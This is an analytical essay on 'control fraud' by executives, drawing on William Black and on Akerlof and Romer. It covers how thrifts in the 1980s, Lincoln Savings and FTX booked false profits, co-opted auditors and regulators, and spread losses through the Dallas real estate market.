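Empire's trades depended on a small circle of promoters, but William Black thinks the general method is simple enough for any lender to copy. Black (2010), in *Testimony before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, the body that Congress set up to study the 2008 crisis, lists four ingredients:

- extremely rapid growth
- bad loans at high interest rates
- extreme leverage, meaning a great deal of borrowing on very little capital
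- grossly inadequate reserves against losses

Rapid growth and bad loans go together because home lending is an old and competitive business. A lender that wants to grow quickly by making good loans has to cut its rates, and its competitors then cut theirs, so its income falls. A lender that does not care about repayment can grow quickly and charge more. James Pierce, who directed the national commission on the thrift crisis, said it paid to seek out bad loans because only people who did not intend to repay would offer the highest fees and rates.

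FCA, a Californian thrift that reached $34 billion in assets before it failed, seems to have worked this way. By one account, it lent to any developer who would pay 20 percent interest plus fees. By another, it bought whatever mortgages brokers in the Southwest offered, resold them to buyers using money it had lent those buyers, and did not hold them to their repayment schedules.

Lending rates in Texas fit the same pattern. Thrifts that later failed charged on average 0.76 percentage points more on mortgages than those that survived. The 35 failed thrifts that had grown by more than 50 percent a year between 1980 and 1984 charged 1.48 points more than the survivors. This is weaker evidence of looting than FCA's conduct, since a thrift gambling on risky borrowers would also charge them more. Akerlof and Romer think fees mattered even more than interest, but data on fees are harder to collect.

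Leverage lets a small amount of the owner's money support a large volume of such loans. In *Oral Testimony of William K. Black*, given to an Irish parliamentary inquiry into that country's banking crisis, Black (2015) stresses that capital is an accounting figure and not a pot of money, so a false profit kept in the thrift becomes capital. In the development-loan example, the first year's $1.36 million profit would support another $45 million of loans under a 3 percent capital requirement. Those loans would produce more false profits, which would support further growth.

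Another rule made this easier. A fast-growing thrift could calculate its required capital from the average of its assets over the current year and the previous four, so loans made in the current year counted at only a fifth of their value. If a thrift had doubled in size every year, the average would be about 39 percent of its current assets, and a 3 percent requirement would amount to only 1.2 percent of them.

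Loss reserves are amounts a lender sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Adding to them reduces reported profits, so trivial reserves keep those profits high. If the thrift with the $20 million loan had expected the project to be worth $6 million, a proper reserve of $14 million would have made the thrift insolvent from the start. Thrifts could inflate profits in a similar way with junk bonds. About a third of the bonds defaulted within eleven or twelve years, but under weak supervision thrifts could report nearly all the interest as income.

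Black sees the same pattern before the 2008 crisis. American banks' reserves had fallen to 1.21 percent of loans by September 2005 and to roughly 1 percent a year later, the lowest level since 1985, while lending standards were collapsing. He argues that the reserves needed to be about thirty times larger, because the banks had set aside less than $100 billion and the International Monetary Fund later estimated losses of $2.7 trillion on assets originated in the United States. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because the estimate includes losses that fell on foreign banks and other investors, for which American banks had no reason to hold reserves.

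Small reserves are also weaker evidence of fraud where the accounting rules discourage larger ones. In his Irish testimony, Black complains that bankers and their auditors read the international standards as forbidding reserves for losses that had not yet appeared. The rule was meant to prevent a different fraud, in which executives hide profits in excessive reserves and release them in a bad year. An honest bank that read the standards this way would also have reported reserves that were too small.

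### Why growth hides the losses

Lenders book fees and interest on a new loan immediately, but the losses come later. Suppose loans go bad after three years and the lender eventually loses a tenth of each year's lending. This year's losses then come from loans made three years ago, when a fast-growing lender was much smaller.

| Annual growth in lending | Lending three years ago, as a share of this year's | Losses now due, as a share of this year's lending |
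|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 3 percent |
| 100 percent | 12.5 percent | 1.25 percent |

The quality of the loans is the same in every row. At 100 percent growth, an arrangement fee of 2.5 percent on new loans would cover the losses twice over, even before interest. If the lender then held its lending at the same level, losses would rise to 2.5 percent of lending in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. The lender would appear to have suddenly become worse at lending, although it had made the bad loans years before.

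Growth has this effect on an honest lender's accounts too, so a fast-growing lender with few defaults may be unsafe without being fraudulent. But an honest lender that expected these losses would set aside a tenth of each loan when making it, so growth would increase its costs along with its income. Rapid growth conceals losses only when the reserves are too small.

Refinancing can delay the losses beyond three years. A lender that replaces a failing loan with a larger new one avoids a default and can book another fee. Black uses the bankers' saying "a rolling loan gathers no loss" to explain why the worst lenders can report few defaults for years. While property prices are rising, other lenders may also refinance the loans without knowing how bad they are. A lender that relies on refinancing has to keep finding new money and willing borrowers, and its losses appear when either runs out.

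Following the recipe does not prove intent, because an incompetent banker could do so while believing his own accounts. Black acknowledges that regulators need time to tell incompetence from fraud. He argues that they should stop reckless lending before they know which it is, since the lending causes losses in either case.

### How the money reached the owners

The simplest way for an owner to turn false profits into his own money is to pay himself. The national commission on the thrift crisis, in a passage Black quotes, found that operators of the typical large failed thrift had drained it through "high dividends and salaries, bonuses, perks and other means." High reported profits make such payments look earned and allow the firm to pay larger dividends under the capital rules.

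Loans were another way to get money out. An owner could borrow from his own thrift on easy terms, or have it lend to a straw borrower, who took out the loan in his own name and shared the money with the owner. He could also sell property to one of the thrift's borrowers. Suppose an owner sells land worth $2 million to a developer for $5 million, which the developer borrows from the thrift without recourse. The thrift's books show only an ordinary property loan. When the developer defaults, the thrift is left with the land and the owner keeps the $5 million.

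Swaps worked in a similar way. Southmark gave its thrift San Jacinto a group of companies in exchange for real estate. No cash had to change hands, and the companies turned out to be worth less than nothing. The government estimated that resolving San Jacinto cost $1.4 billion, but that figure covers all the thrift's losses, so it does not show how much Southmark gained from the swap.

Unlike dividends, insider deals do not require reported profits. The owner in the land example would get his $5 million even if the thrift reported no profit that year. False profits still help him because they keep regulators from closing the thrift before he can make the next deal.

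*Thrift Failures* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, examined the records of 26 failed thrifts that accounted for more than half of the insurer's estimated losses on failures between January 1985 and September 1987. Of these, 21 had done prohibited business with insiders or affiliated companies, 17 had not obtained accurate appraisals for real estate projects, and 24 had not properly assessed whether borrowers could repay. GAO chose these thrifts because they were costly, so the proportions do not describe the whole industry. A comparison group of 26 solvent thrifts in the same regional economies had generally obeyed the rules.

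### How much did the owners take?

In his comments on Akerlof and Romer's paper, Robert Hall thought the main gap in the argument was that it explained in detail how thrifts exaggerated their income but had very little on how owners took money out. The paper's test for looting is whether a thrift made loans that paid very well at first but that no reasonable person could expect to be repaid. A thrift could meet this test without its owner gaining anything. Hall pointed out that the paper's account of Empire did not mention whether its owners had received anything. He thought the evidence would also fit managers who "got caught up in a frenzy of bad lending" and gained little from it.

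In the Empire criminal case, the Fifth Circuit said the exact amount Blain received was unclear, but Sinclair testified that it was $16.1 million, far more than the few million dollars Hall thought an owner could take legally. Sinclair had pleaded guilty and was testifying for the government, so his figure deserves some caution. Even a much smaller sum would show that Blain had a personal stake in the land trades, which makes a frenzy of bad lending an unlikely explanation for Empire.

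Gregory Mankiw questioned whether looting was the main motive. If it had been, he argued, owners must have profited even when their thrifts failed, and they should now be living well. He was not convinced that they were, though he acknowledged that successful looters would not advertise their wealth. Blain's conviction does not settle the question, because an owner decides whether to loot based on what he expects to keep, and in the early 1980s he could reasonably have thought prosecution unlikely.

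Black points out that large dividends and salaries attracted regulators' attention, which helps explain why the money is hard to trace. An owner who wanted to avoid scrutiny would keep both modest and take most of his money through land sales and front men, where it would not appear in the accounts as a payment to him.

Owners who wanted to go on taking money also had to keep the thrift open, which could mean further crimes. When the interest set aside in a development loan ran out, the owner had to find another borrower to take over the project before the first one defaulted. The new loan had to be larger than the old one, so it needed a higher appraisal. If the new borrower had already reached the legal limit on loans to one person, the owner needed a front man or had to break the limit. GAO found that 23 of the 26 failed thrifts it examined had exceeded that limit. Its counts of violations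 don't measure how much money the owners took.

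## How a chief executive turns safeguards into allies

A lender that makes loans it expects to lose money on has to get each one past people whose job is to refuse such loans. Black (2009), in *The Disastrous Unexpected Consequences of Private Compensation Reforms*, counts roughly a dozen such checks at a large lender. They include underwriters, a credit committee, a risk manager, internal auditors and the board inside the firm, and the audit firm, appraisers and rating agencies outside it. Black argues that so many checks could not all fail by chance and stay broken for five years, so the people running the firm must have broken them.

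A shared belief is another possible explanation, besides chance. If everyone at a lender believes that house prices will keep rising, the underwriter, the auditor and the rating agency may all make the same honest mistake. Black's case is stronger where he describes how an executive could disable the checks. His 2010 testimony on the financial crisis lists four things that he thinks only a chief executive can do.

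| What the executive does | Whom this neutralises | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes the firm's operations for fraud | Underwriters and others who would refuse a bad loan | A firm growing much faster than its rivals |
| Sets the tone and wins over the controls | Staff, internal auditors and outside professionals | Clean audits and favourable appraisals |
| Takes money out through normal-looking pay | Shareholders and prosecutors | Large rewards for record profits |
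| Changes the firm's surroundings | Regulators | A businessman who objects to red tape |

### Staff with a stake in the numbers

An executive who wants bad loans cannot openly ask his employees for them, but he can pay loan officers by the amount they lend and ignore whether the borrowers repay. The officers who make the worst loans then earn the most, others copy them, and the most scrupulous leave. Superiors overrule officers who reject bad loans and can dismiss those who persist, which their colleagues will notice. The executive never has to order a particular fraud, or even know about it, so he can plausibly deny responsibility.

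He can also decide which procedures stay in place. Loan officers at Ameriquest, a large mortgage lender, would call one appraiser after another until one gave a value high enough for the loan to go through. *The Best Way to Rob a Bank is still to Own One* (Black, 2012) retells the journalist Michael Hudson's story of Wendell Raphael, the company's loan quality officer, who changed the computer system to allow only five attempts per loan. Senior loan officers objected, and the limit lasted one morning.

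Bonuses also discourage whistleblowing, which is the most common way the authorities learn of these frauds. Even an internal complaint is dangerous to an executive, because he can no longer claim ignorance once he has been warned. If the firm also pays bonuses to junior staff, an employee who reports the fraud loses his own bonus and costs his friends theirs. Black thinks the loss to friends deters more people than the loss of their own bonus.

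His most striking example comes from Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, which paid bonuses if earnings reached $6.46 a share. In a speech in 2000, the head of internal audit told his staff that they must have the figure "branded" in their brains. He sent the text to the chief executive, Franklin Raines, who praised it. The bonuses gave the internal auditors a financial interest in a number they were supposed to check. The speech does not show that Raines wanted false accounts. Bebchuk and Fried, the pay experts whom Black cites on Fannie Mae, wrote that they did not know whether the incentives had influenced Raines, and in 2012 a federal judge dismissed investors' fraud claims against him.

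A careless executive could set up the same bonuses as a dishonest one and get the same bad loans. An executive's response to a warning is better evidence of his intentions than the bonuses or the loans. An honest executive who learned that his staff were shopping for appraisals would have kept a limit like Raphael's and probably tightened it.

### Why reputable auditors signed the accounts

Black says that large thrift frauds invariably used a top-tier audit firm and obtained clean opinions for several years. The national commission found that abusive thrift operators sought out compliant accountants, so that "the bad professionals forced out the good". These claims appear to conflict, because top-tier firms seem an unlikely place to look for compliant accountants.

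An audit firm's reputation belongs to the whole firm, but a single partner usually runs each audit. That partner's income and standing may depend heavily on keeping one large client, and the client chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it. An executive needs only one accommodating partner at a famous firm. The firm's name then reassures lenders and regulators, and if the thrift fails, the executive can say that he relied on his auditors.

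An auditor could also sign misleading accounts without being corrupt. He checks whether the accounts follow the accounting rules, and in the early 1980s those rules let thrifts count goodwill as capital. Accounting practice in Texas also let them book interest that no borrower had paid. The auditor depends on appraisers for property values. A clean opinion on a thrift's 1984 accounts is therefore weak evidence against him unless there is also evidence that he knew the deals or the appraisals were false.

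An appraiser's approval carried less prestige, but appraisers were easier to pressure. In a 2007 survey that Black quotes, 90 percent said someone had pressed them to raise a valuation, up from 55 percent in 2003, and 68 percent said they had lost a client after refusing. Mortgage brokers were the most common source of pressure, named by 71 percent, while 33 percent named lenders. Much of the pressure therefore came from people the lenders did not directly employ, but Black argues that the lenders paid those brokers by volume and could have refused the inflated appraisals.

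### Ordinary pay and friendlier regulators

A chief executive who takes his money as pay, instead of through land deals, can point to a board that approved it and audited profits that appear to justify it. A prosecutor has to show that the profits were false and that the executive knew it. Black thinks a year or two of such pay is enough to retire on.

Honest firms pay their executives in much the same way, so outsiders can't easily spot a fraudulent firm by the form of its pay. This kind of pay may also distort decisions at honest firms. Black cites a survey of 401 finance chiefs in which 78 percent said they would knowingly sacrifice some of the firm's value to make its earnings look smoother. That is not necessarily fraud, but it suggests that many executives who would never falsify an account will manage the business for the sake of reported earnings.

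A chief executive can change the firm's surroundings by lobbying for weaker rules or by moving to where the rules do not apply. In 1990 and 1991, thrift regulators in California cracked down on mortgages made without checking the borrower's income. Roland Arnall, who ran Long Beach Savings, responded by giving up its thrift charter and deposit insurance and turning it into the company that became Ameriquest, which the thrift regulator had no authority over. Black, who was one of those regulators, regards the crackdown as a success that pushed the lending somewhere worse. Years later Countrywide, another big mortgage lender, left the national bank regulator for the thrift regulator, which by Black's account had promised it a warm welcome.

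Switching regulators is legal, and an honest firm might do it to save money. The switch is more suspicious when a firm makes it just as its regulator objects to a practice, then continues the practice.

### Planned fraud and fraud out of desperation

Black's distinction between opportunistic and reactive fraud fits Akerlof and Romer's model. Opportunistic fraud, by people who seek out a firm to steal from it, increases with M*, the most an owner can extract. Among the conditions Black lists as encouraging fraud, easy entry, weak supervision, rapid growth and assets without a clear market price make extraction easier. Severe losses across an industry, also on the list, lower V*, the value of running a firm honestly, and so encourage reactive fraud by executives whose firms are failing.

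The Indian software company Satyam looks like a reactive case. In January 2009 its founder, Ramalinga Raju, confessed to overstating its cash by about $1 billion. He wrote that a small gap between real and reported profits had grown until he could not close it. But the claim that a fraud began in desperation often comes from the person who committed it, and investigators alleged that Raju's family had been selling shares at inflated prices. The economist Jayati Ghosh, whom Black quotes, used the theory of control fraud to argue that nothing peculiar to Indian regulation had caused the fraud. Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited the accounts, which fits Black's point about reputable firms.

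Screening the people who buy lenders can keep out an opportunist, but it does nothing about a manager who has run the firm honestly for twenty years. The risk that he turns to fraud depends on how long regulators let a failing firm stay open. In the early 1980s, regulators left hundreds of insolvent thrifts open and let almost anyone buy a thrift.

### Charles Keating and Lincoln Savings

Keating was a Phoenix property developer and the chairman of American Continental, a homebuilder. In 1984 American Continental bought Lincoln Savings, a thrift in Irvine, California, for $51 million. Regulators approved the purchase even though Keating had settled Securities and Exchange Commission charges in 1979, without admitting wrongdoing, over improper loans to insiders at another company. California's rules let Lincoln invest in almost anything. Within about four years its assets grew from roughly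 $1.1 billion to more than $5 billion, and it moved from home loans into land, junk bonds and luxury hotels.

Lincoln reported profits on land sales in which the buyer's down payment came, directly or indirectly, from Lincoln itself. Under a tax-sharing agreement, Lincoln then paid its parent, American Continental, more than $90 million for taxes on its reported profits, although the parent owed little or no tax. Such agreements are normal between a company and its subsidiary, so the payments drew less attention than a dividend of the same size would have.

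Arthur Andersen resigned as Lincoln's auditor in 1986, and Arthur Young took over. Jack Atchison, the Arthur Young partner in charge, wrote to senators defending Lincoln and later joined Keating's company at a salary of about $930,000. In 1990 a federal judge, Stanley Sporkin, upheld the government's seizure of Lincoln and asked where its accountants and lawyers had been while the improper deals went through. Arthur Young had by then merged into Ernst & Young, which paid $400 million in 1992 to settle the government's claims over its audits of Lincoln and several other thrifts.

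From late 1986, American Continental also raised money from Lincoln's depositors by selling them its own bonds in Lincoln's branches. More than 20,000 people, many of them retired, bought over $200 million of the bonds. The buyers had little chance of judging the risk, and some believed that the government insured the bonds as it did their deposits. The bonds were subordinated, meaning that other creditors would be paid first. Economists had hoped that holders of subordinated debt would watch a thrift closely because they would lose money early, but Black says that these investors never effectively restrained a fraudulent one.

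Lincoln's main obstacle was the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. Under Edwin Gray, the Board had limited thrifts' direct investments in property and other ventures, and Lincoln had exceeded the limit by about $600 million. Black (2004), in *The Imperium Strikes Back*, describes how Keating tried to get round Gray. Keating hired economists, including Alan Greenspan, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, to argue against the rule. The Reagan administration tried to appoint two members of Keating's choosing to the three-member Board, which would have given him a majority. One of them, Lee Henkel, took a seat but resigned within months, after proposing a rule change that would have helped Lincoln.

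Keating also turned to five senators: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. He had raised about $1.3 million for their campaigns and causes. In April 1987 four of them met Gray, and a week later all five met the San Francisco regulators, including Black. The regulators said they were about to refer Lincoln to criminal prosecutors. The senators maintained that they had only asked whether the regulators were treating a constituent fairly. In 1991 the Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston and criticised the other four, Glenn and McCain most mildly.

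Gray's term ended in mid-1987, and Danny Wall replaced him. The San Francisco office had recommended that the government take over Lincoln. According to Black, Wall's head of supervision, Darrell Dochow, led the effort to take the case away from that office because it would not change its recommendation. Keating also targeted individual regulators. In Senate testimony, Black quotes a written order that Lincoln's "HIGHEST PRIORITY" should be to "GET BLACK", and Common Dreams (2005) reports that the FBI investigated Black at Keating's instigation.

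American Continental kept selling bonds until early 1989. It filed for bankruptcy that April, and the government seized Lincoln the next day, almost two years after the San Francisco office had recommended doing so. The usual estimate of the government's loss is about $3 billion. Wall resigned after a House committee held hearings on the case. Dochow moved to a field post in Seattle and later became head of the thrift regulator's western region, where he let another lender, IndyMac, backdate documents to make its capital look sufficient.

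A California jury convicted Keating of 17 counts of securities fraud in December 1991, and a federal jury convicted him of 73 counts, including racketeering and fraud, in January 1993. He served about four and a half years in prison. In 1996 a federal judge overturned the state conviction because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury, and then overturned the federal one because jurors had learned of the state conviction. In 1999 Keating pleaded guilty to four federal counts of wire and bankruptcy fraud and was sentenced to time served. He admitted taking about $1 million from American Continental when he knew it was about to collapse. State prosecutors dropped their case the following year.

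Keating's plea establishes that he took money dishonestly at the end, but not that he bought Lincoln in order to loot it, so it confirms only part of Black's account. Much of what is known about the struggle with the regulators comes from Black, who took part in it, although the ethics committee and Judge Sporkin examined parts of it independently.

Lincoln also differs from the model in two ways. First, Keating controlled the thrift through its parent, while Lincoln had its own president, Ray Fidel, who pleaded guilty to fraud. Second, several safeguards never became allies. Arthur Andersen left, Gray refused to give way and the San Francisco office stood by its recommendation. Keating needed a new auditor and a new supervisor, and Washington provided the new supervisor.

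### FTX and the account that could go below zero

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX let its customers trade with borrowed money. If the collateral fell too low, the software sold the customer's positions before the losses could reach anyone else. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder and chief executive, presented this as one of the exchange's main protections. He also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of FTX's customers.

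FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified at the 2023 trial that in 2019 he and the engineer Nishad Singh changed the code, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero. Alameda was also exempt from automatic sales and eventually had a credit line of $65 billion. In effect, it could withdraw other customers' money. Many customers had also sent their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. By the time FTX collapsed in November 2022, Alameda owed about $8 billion that it could not repay.

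The protection still worked on everyone else, so a customer who tested it would have found nothing wrong. Wang also testified that FTX published a false figure for the size of its insurance fund, which was meant to cover losses. The software produced the figure by multiplying trading volume by a random number.

Bankman-Fried needed the help of only a few people. Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, all pleaded guilty and testified against him. Ellison said that in June 2022 he told her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money, and that she drafted seven versions of its balance sheet so that he could choose one to send to a lender. Singh said he learned the full size of the shortfall only that September, although he had helped to write the exemption three years earlier. Bankman-Fried testified that he had wanted to stop the software from selling Alameda's positions by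 mistake and had not known how the exemption worked.

The jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, reports that a prosecutor told the appeal judges that several executives had described him knowingly spending customers' money on investments and political causes. On 12 June 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction and called the government's evidence, even "conservatively stated, robust", according to Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*. It also upheld the order to forfeit $11 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

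In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. He argues that the trial judge wrongly stopped him from showing that FTX and Alameda had enough assets to repay everyone, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The appeals court had relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 ruling that a person can commit wire fraud without intending his victim to lose money overall. The Supreme Court should decide later this year whether to hear the case, and it accepts very few such petitions. His request for a pardon is also pending, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026).

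Many classes of FTX customers have recovered the full value of their claims, measured at November 2022 prices. Prices were low then and later rose steeply, so a customer who had held bitcoin received far less than the coins would have been worth. The repayments bear on whether Bankman-Fried looted FTX or gambled with money he expected to return, which remains uncertain. Either would be control fraud, since the jury found that he had used the firm to deceive people.

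FTX departs from Black's theory in other ways. Its auditors, Armanino and Prager Metis, were not among the largest firms. Bankman-Fried took his money mainly through loans, including about $1 billion in his own name, rather than through salary or bonuses. Most importantly, the company had few safeguards to co-opt. John Ray, who ran it in bankruptcy, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

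A commenter on Schneier on Security's post about control fraud thought that Bernard Madoff's investment fraud was ordinary fraud because his firm had no internal watchdogs to corrupt. Much of what happened at FTX would be ordinary fraud by that test. The liquidation software is the exception, because it was a working safeguard and its builders wrote an exemption into it.

### Whether only a chief executive can do it

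Black (2005), in *Control Frauds as Financial Super-Predators*, describes accounting control frauds as "frauds led by the CEO". If that is the definition, the claim that only a chief executive can commit one is true by definition and is not an empirical finding. In his later testimony, Black writes that the person in control is "typically" the chief executive, which allows exceptions. He also cites the FBI's finding that 80 percent of mortgage fraud losses involve lending industry insiders, but that figure covers all insiders, so it provides little evidence about chief executives.

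Enron is a poor counterexample, though another commenter on Schneier's post offered it as one because some people thought its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, had been innocent of the scheme. A jury convicted Lay in 2006, along with Jeffrey Skilling, who had been chief executive for part of 2001. A judge vacated Lay's conviction because he died before he could appeal.

HealthSouth, an American hospital company, is harder to classify. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud that overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and all five said the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had directed it. A jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a state judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, found him responsible and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion. Black would expect a chief executive to be well protected from prosecution, so the acquittal is little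 evidence against his theory. But if a conviction would fit the theory too, criminal verdicts cannot do much to test it.

Nick Leeson is a clearer exception. He was a trader in the Singapore office of Barings, a British bank, and he also ran the department that recorded and settled his trades. He hid his losses in an unused account. They had reached £827 million when they were discovered in 1995, and they destroyed the bank. Leeson had done inside one office what Black describes for a whole firm, but he could not choose the auditors or set the bank's strategy. His personal gains were mostly bonuses, and he was gambling that he could win the money back.

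The Leeson and Keating cases both suggest that a person's title matters less than their authority over the people who do the checking. At FTX, the engineers had some of that authority too. Wang and Singh could write an exemption into the code, and in principle could have written one for an account of their own. Bankman-Fried could tell them to write an exemption, decide how Alameda spent the money, and publicly assure customers that their funds were safe.

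## How looting spread through Texas and how regulators stopped it

When a thrift financed unwanted offices, its borrowers bid up the price of land, and honest developers in the same city took the higher price as a sign of growing demand. Akerlof and Romer modeled the Dallas land market to show how a few looters could start a boom this way. Black's account of how looting spread focuses on the appraisers and accountants whose approval the looters needed.

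### How a few looters can start a boom

The model has two kinds of developer. Informed developers know A, the true strength of demand for new buildings, which depends on such things as how many people are moving to the city and how much they earn. Copycats do not know A, so they infer it from the price of land. Akerlof and Romer compare them to investors who buy a little of every share and leave the research to others. Inferring demand from land prices usually works, because prices normally rise only when people with good information want to buy.

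Let p be the price of land and β the copycats' share of the market. The two groups buy these amounts of land:

- informed developers: (1 − β)(A − bp)
- copycats: β(Aᵉ − bp)

Here Aᵉ is the copycats' estimate of A, and b measures how strongly a higher price discourages buyers. Landowners sell d + ep parcels, so e measures how much more land they sell when the price rises. Without looters, copycats can infer A exactly from the price, using the rule Aᵉ = d + (b + e)p. Their purchases then equal β(d + ep), a fixed share of all the land sold. Informed developers buy less land when the price rises, but copycats buy more.

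Now suppose that looting thrifts lend N dollars to developers who do not care about making a profit. If each parcel takes B dollars of building, these borrowers want N/B parcels. They and the thrifts hide what they are doing, so the copycats keep their old rule and mistake the new demand for growth in the city. The price of land rises by

[1/(1 − β)] × (N/B) × [1/(b + e)].

If every developer were informed, the price would rise by (N/B)/(b + e). Copycats multiply this increase by 1/(1 − β), where β is their share of the market, so the increase doubles when they make up half the market and is ten times as large when they make up 90 percent. At 90 percent, they take nine of every ten extra parcels that a higher price brings onto the market, so the price has to rise ten times as far to leave enough land for the looters' borrowers.

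In the invented example below, those borrowers want ten parcels. For each $1,000 increase in price, sellers offer five more parcels, and developers would buy five fewer if they were all informed.

| Copycats' share of the market | Rise in price | Looters' borrowers | Informed developers | Copycats | Extra parcels developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $1,000 | +10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 percent | $2,000 | +10 | −5 | +5 | 10 |
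| 90 percent | $10,000 | +10 | −5 | +45 | 50 |

In the last row, honest developers buy most of the extra land. The boom ends when something, such as persistent vacancies, reveals the true value of A. The new buildings remain, so the price of developed property falls below its level before the looting. The looters' borrowers default, as they always expected to, and some honest developers fail too. New building may then stop for years until demand catches up.

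### What happened in Dallas

Akerlof and Romer compare Dallas with Houston. Energy companies occupied 45 percent of office space in Houston and 10.5 percent in Dallas and Fort Worth. The construction figures are in millions of square feet, and those for 1985 are estimates.

| Year | Dallas/Fort Worth: offices built | Dallas/Fort Worth: vacant | Houston: offices built | Houston: vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
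| 1981 | 7.7 | 8% | 17.2 | 6% |
| 1982 | 14.8 | 11% | 22.5 | 8% |
| 1983 | 14.9 | 20% | 29.2 | 20% |
| 1984 | 10.8 | 19% | 10.9 | 24% |
| 1985 | 20.0 | 23% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1986 | 14.1 | 32% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 1987 | 7.3 | 32% | 0.6 | 29% |
| 1988 | 2.3 | 32% | 0.8 | 26% |

Construction in Houston rose and fell with the price of oil. By 1983 a fifth of the offices were empty in both Houston and the Dallas-Fort Worth area, but from 1984 to 1987 developers built 52 million square feet in Dallas and Fort Worth and only 19 million in Houston. Large buildings take a couple of years to finish, so some of the Dallas offices completed in 1984 and 1985 were probably under way before the vacancies appeared, but that cannot explain the 14 million square feet built there in 1986.

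Houston had overbuilt just as badly a few years earlier, so overbuilding alone is not evidence of looting. Dallas was unusual because lenders kept financing new offices for so long. Between 1982 and 1986, the assets of Texas banks grew by 27 percent, those of Texas thrifts by 99 percent, and those of a notorious group of forty thrifts by 299 percent. Gregory Mankiw pointed out that if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, people might now praise the owners of these thrifts for their foresight. Higher oil prices would certainly have filled some offices, but this defence fits Houston better than Dallas, whose economy depended much less on oil.

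The losses spread to lenders that had not joined in the looting. In 1987 borrowers were behind on 29 percent of real estate loans at Texas thrifts. At Texas banks, which had stricter regulators, 13 percent of such loans were nonperforming, the worst level since the Great Depression. The model predicts this spread, although the fall in oil prices would have hurt the banks even without any looting.

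Robert Hall objected that the model requires "incredible naivete" among honest developers and lenders. He wrote that it fails if they read the *National Real Estate Investor News*, the trade paper from which Akerlof and Romer took much of their evidence. In June 1982 a Dallas developer, Mark Pogue, asked in its pages how the market would absorb "these millions of square feet". In October 1983 McDonald Williams of Trammell Crow, one of the country's most successful developers, blamed the thrifts for much of the overbuilding. By June 1985 Wayne Swearingen was complaining that lenders gave developers with empty buildings "money to start another one".

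These warnings support the claim that informed developers existed and knew where the money was coming from, but they weaken the claim that everyone else was fooled, since any developer could have read them. It is easier to believe that appraisers, and the lenders who relied on them, were fooled. An appraiser normally values a plot from recent sales of similar plots, so even an honest one will pass an inflated price on to the next deal. Black quotes a 2009 Treasury report on mortgage fraud that describes a "snowball effect" in which legitimate appraisers use fraudulent values.

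Akerlof and Romer did not estimate how many Dallas developers were copycats, so the multiplier of ten is only an illustration. Hall accepted that generous thrift lending explained part of the overbuilding, but he was not sure that a multiplier was needed to explain the rest. Nearly a quarter of offices were empty by 1985, so the thrifts' own lending seems to explain the last years of the boom better than mistaken optimism does.

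The weakest part of Akerlof and Romer's case is their application of the copycat idea to junk bonds. Michael Milken of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert largely created the market for new junk bonds in the 1980s, and investors trusted him because few of his bonds seemed to default. Akerlof and Romer suspected that thrifts under his influence had bought new bonds from companies that would otherwise have defaulted on old ones. Eleven thrifts with close ties to Milken held 69 percent of the industry's $13.2 billion of junk bonds. By the end of 1992, 45 percent of Drexel's refinancing issues had defaulted, compared with 26 percent for other firms, but Drexel may have had weaker clients. Much of the evidence about the thrifts comes from an FDIC complaint that Milken settled before trial. Hall called the argument "a stretch", and Akerlof and Romer claimed only that it deserved a hearing.

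### How honest professionals lost business

Gresham's law is the observation that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and keep the sound ones. Akerlof described a similar effect in a 1970 article on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Black uses the term "Gresham's dynamic" for a market in which cheats gain an advantage and drive out honest competitors.

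Suppose a developer needs a $2 million plot appraised at $5 million. An honest appraiser gives the lower figure and loses the client, while a less scrupulous one earns the fee and gets the developer's next call. Nobody has to threaten the honest appraiser or agree on a plan. In the 2007 survey of appraisers that Black quotes, 45 percent said they had gone unpaid for at least one appraisal. The national commission found the same process among the thrifts' accountants, where the bad forced out the good.

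This process depends on clients who want inflated appraisals. A lender that expects to be repaid wants accurate ones, because it will have to sell the property if the borrower defaults, and it will stop using an appraiser who inflates values. Dishonest appraisers do better only while enough of their clients are looters or people, such as brokers, who earn a fee whether or not the loan is repaid. The effect should therefore fade after regulators close the looting thrifts, although honest appraisers who have left the trade may not return.

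Gresham's dynamic also worsens the copycat problem. As honest appraisers leave, recorded land values become a poorer guide to real values, and developers and banks that rely on those records make larger mistakes.

In his 2012 postscript Black lists nine features that make an environment more criminogenic, or likelier to produce widespread fraud:

- weak rules, weak supervision, or little chance of prosecution
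- assets whose market value is hard to check
- the opportunity to grow rapidly
- the ability to borrow heavily on little capital
- very high executive pay based on short-term profits
- easy entry for new owners
- a price bubble in the assets that are hard to value
- no enforceable requirement to set aside enough for future loan losses
- severe losses across the industry, which can push honest executives into fraud

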